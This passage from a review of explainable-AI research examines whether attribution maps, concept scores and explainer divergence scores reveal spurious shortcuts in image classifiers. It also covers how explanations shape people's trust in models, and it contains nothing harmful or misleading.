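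TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the team supplied those concepts, but it did not detect blur. When the team tested only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores did not differ significantly between reliant and normal networks for any artifact. The team also tried ACE, which looks for concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

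### The study of 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told one group about possible spurious signals and kept the other group unaware. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, unaware | Normal model, told | Reliant model, unaware | Reliant model, told |
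|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had been told about spurious signals and saw TCAV scores rejected the model that relied on such a signal, giving it a median rating of 2. TCAV is therefore a partial exception to the paper's negative findings.

The explanations still helped the unaware group somewhat. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the median rating was one point lower for the reliant model than for the normal one, while people without explanations rated both models 4. Participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations became more doubtful but did not reject the reliant model. Influential training images also lowered the rating of the normal model, so they seem to have created doubt in general. The medians are a coarse measure, and 99 of the 200 participants had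 little or no familiarity with machine learning, so specialists might do better.

### Can a program see what people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations often contain evidence of a spurious correlation in a form that people cannot see. For each artifact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 normal ones to classify simple computer-drawn shapes. They then used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would give 0.5.

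For maps made with integrated gradients, the scores were:

| Artifact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The unrelated images neither contained the artifact nor belonged to the class linked to it. An ideal map of one of these images would highlight only the shape, whichever kind of network produced the map. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious clue in the maps of unrelated 3dshapes images, yet the classifier was almost always right.

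They also criticised the similarity measures. In a test with artificial maps, pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, close to the 1.000 of a perfect map. But Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between random images, so the two teams presumably scaled their images differently. Without a baseline, a similarity of 0.6 is hard to interpret in either paper.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues mainly asked whether a person would notice an unknown artifact, while Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the explanations contain any trace of it. Cardozo and colleagues also trained their classifier on 70 networks with the same artifact it had to detect, and an engineer who could train those networks would already know what to look for. A stricter test would be to train the classifier on networks that rely on squares and test it on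 networks that rely on stripes.

### Judging maps without a right answer

For most real predictions, nobody knows what the correct attribution map looks like. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) separates two ways of scoring maps. Localisation measures check whether a map highlights the labelled object, but if the network relies on the background, the map should highlight the background instead. Faithfulness measures remove or restore the highlighted regions and record how the prediction changes.

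Sundararajan and colleagues warned that a faithfulness score may drop simply because the altered picture looks like nothing in the training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, adds that faithfulness tests are sensitive to the size of the removed regions, what replaces them, and whether they track confidence in the predicted class or the true one.

A map that fits tightly can also be misleading. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026) used 200 images to compare Grad-CAM with a variant whose maps fit tightly around the fingers. When only the region marked by the tighter maps was left visible, the network's confidence fell by 97.4% on average. The paper concludes that Grad-CAM's broader maps were more faithful because the network used the whole hand. But the 97.4% figure comes from a measure called average drop, which *SVD-Fusion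 CAM* avoids because the measure has a known flaw.

Planted faults provide a clearer test. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes networks that learned to associate a small patch with dogs and then mistook ships with the patch for dogs. As the patch became more common in training, a larger share of the most important pixels fell inside it. The test used images of ships with the patch added, which fits Adebayo and colleagues' advice to check a suspected visible artifact on images that contain it and to explain the class linked to it.

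*Hide and Seek* (2026) scores the importance of concepts instead of pixels. As networks depended more on a planted shortcut, their accuracy on clean images fell, and so did the importance scores of real concepts. The correlation between accuracy and these scores was 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. A drop in the scores of real concepts might therefore indicate a shortcut that nobody has named, provided there is another network to compare with.

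### Using maps and slices together

A map can suggest which feature is involved in a slice's errors, and the slice can show how often they happen. Barlow already uses heatmaps to help people name the features in its error trees, and GH-ESD checks its phrases against individual regions of an image. (The semantic heatmaps of Hu and colleagues are not attribution maps, because their cells compare pairs of concepts.)

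Whether attribution maps can reveal the chest-drain fault depends on which slice one examines. Maps of the missed collapsed lungs cannot highlight drains, because those images contain none. Maps of the false alarms might highlight them, as in the third column of the table for the linear classifier, where the drain accounts for the entire positive contribution. Someone who suspects the drain can then compare the error rates with and without it, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did.

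Maps can also expose a fault that causes few errors in the available data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". Its accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. Slice discovery might have missed this fault, because the same headers appeared in the test data.

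Looking at attribution maps one by one does not show how common a pattern is. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that most studies of maps lack a statistical test across the whole dataset, and proposes comparing the regions important to different networks' predictions. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to find groups of images with similar patterns.

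Their method uses the network under inspection, another trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex, and a reference network trained on data balanced for that attribute. It divides each network's map into a grid and ranks the cells by importance. For each image, it then removes from the first two rankings whatever the reference ranking can predict, and calculates

ρ = corr(r_inspected, r_attribute),

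where each r is what remains of a ranking. A high ρ means that the inspected network and the attribute network emphasise similar regions beyond what the reference network explains. A matching calculation measures agreement with the reference network. Clustering the images by the cells that contribute to these two scores gives groups with different error rates, so an auditor can start with the worst.

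The method requires labels for the suspected attribute, so it cannot find a completely unknown one. A cell also counts as contributing when it ranks lower than expected for both networks, so the final map can highlight a region that is important to neither network.

### Trust in trees and maps

People may prefer one kind of explanation without understanding the model any better. Wan and colleagues compared their neural-backed trees with saliency maps in several surveys. In one, people saw explanations for three images and had to pick the one the model had misclassified. They were right in 237 of 600 responses when shown the tree's decisions, and in 87 of 600 when shown the maps and class probabilities. Guessing would give about 200, so people did only slightly better than chance with the trees, and the maps seem to have pointed them towards the wrong image.

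In another survey, people classified heavily blurred images with help from both models, whose predictions always differed. The participants' answers matched the tree's prediction 52% of the time and the ordinary network's 28% of the time. Wan and colleagues describe this as an improvement in trust, but the extra trust was unwarranted because each model was right on only 30% of the images.

They also asked people which explanation they would trust when both models made the same prediction. Of the 374 who chose one, 65.9% preferred the tree. On images that the models had misclassified, 73.5% preferred it, so the preference was stronger when the prediction should not have been trusted.

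*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* cites studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system whether or not it was right, so more trust is not always a good sign. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports that the better people understood biased models, the less they trusted them. Showing explicit attribution values helped people understand the models and detect the bias.
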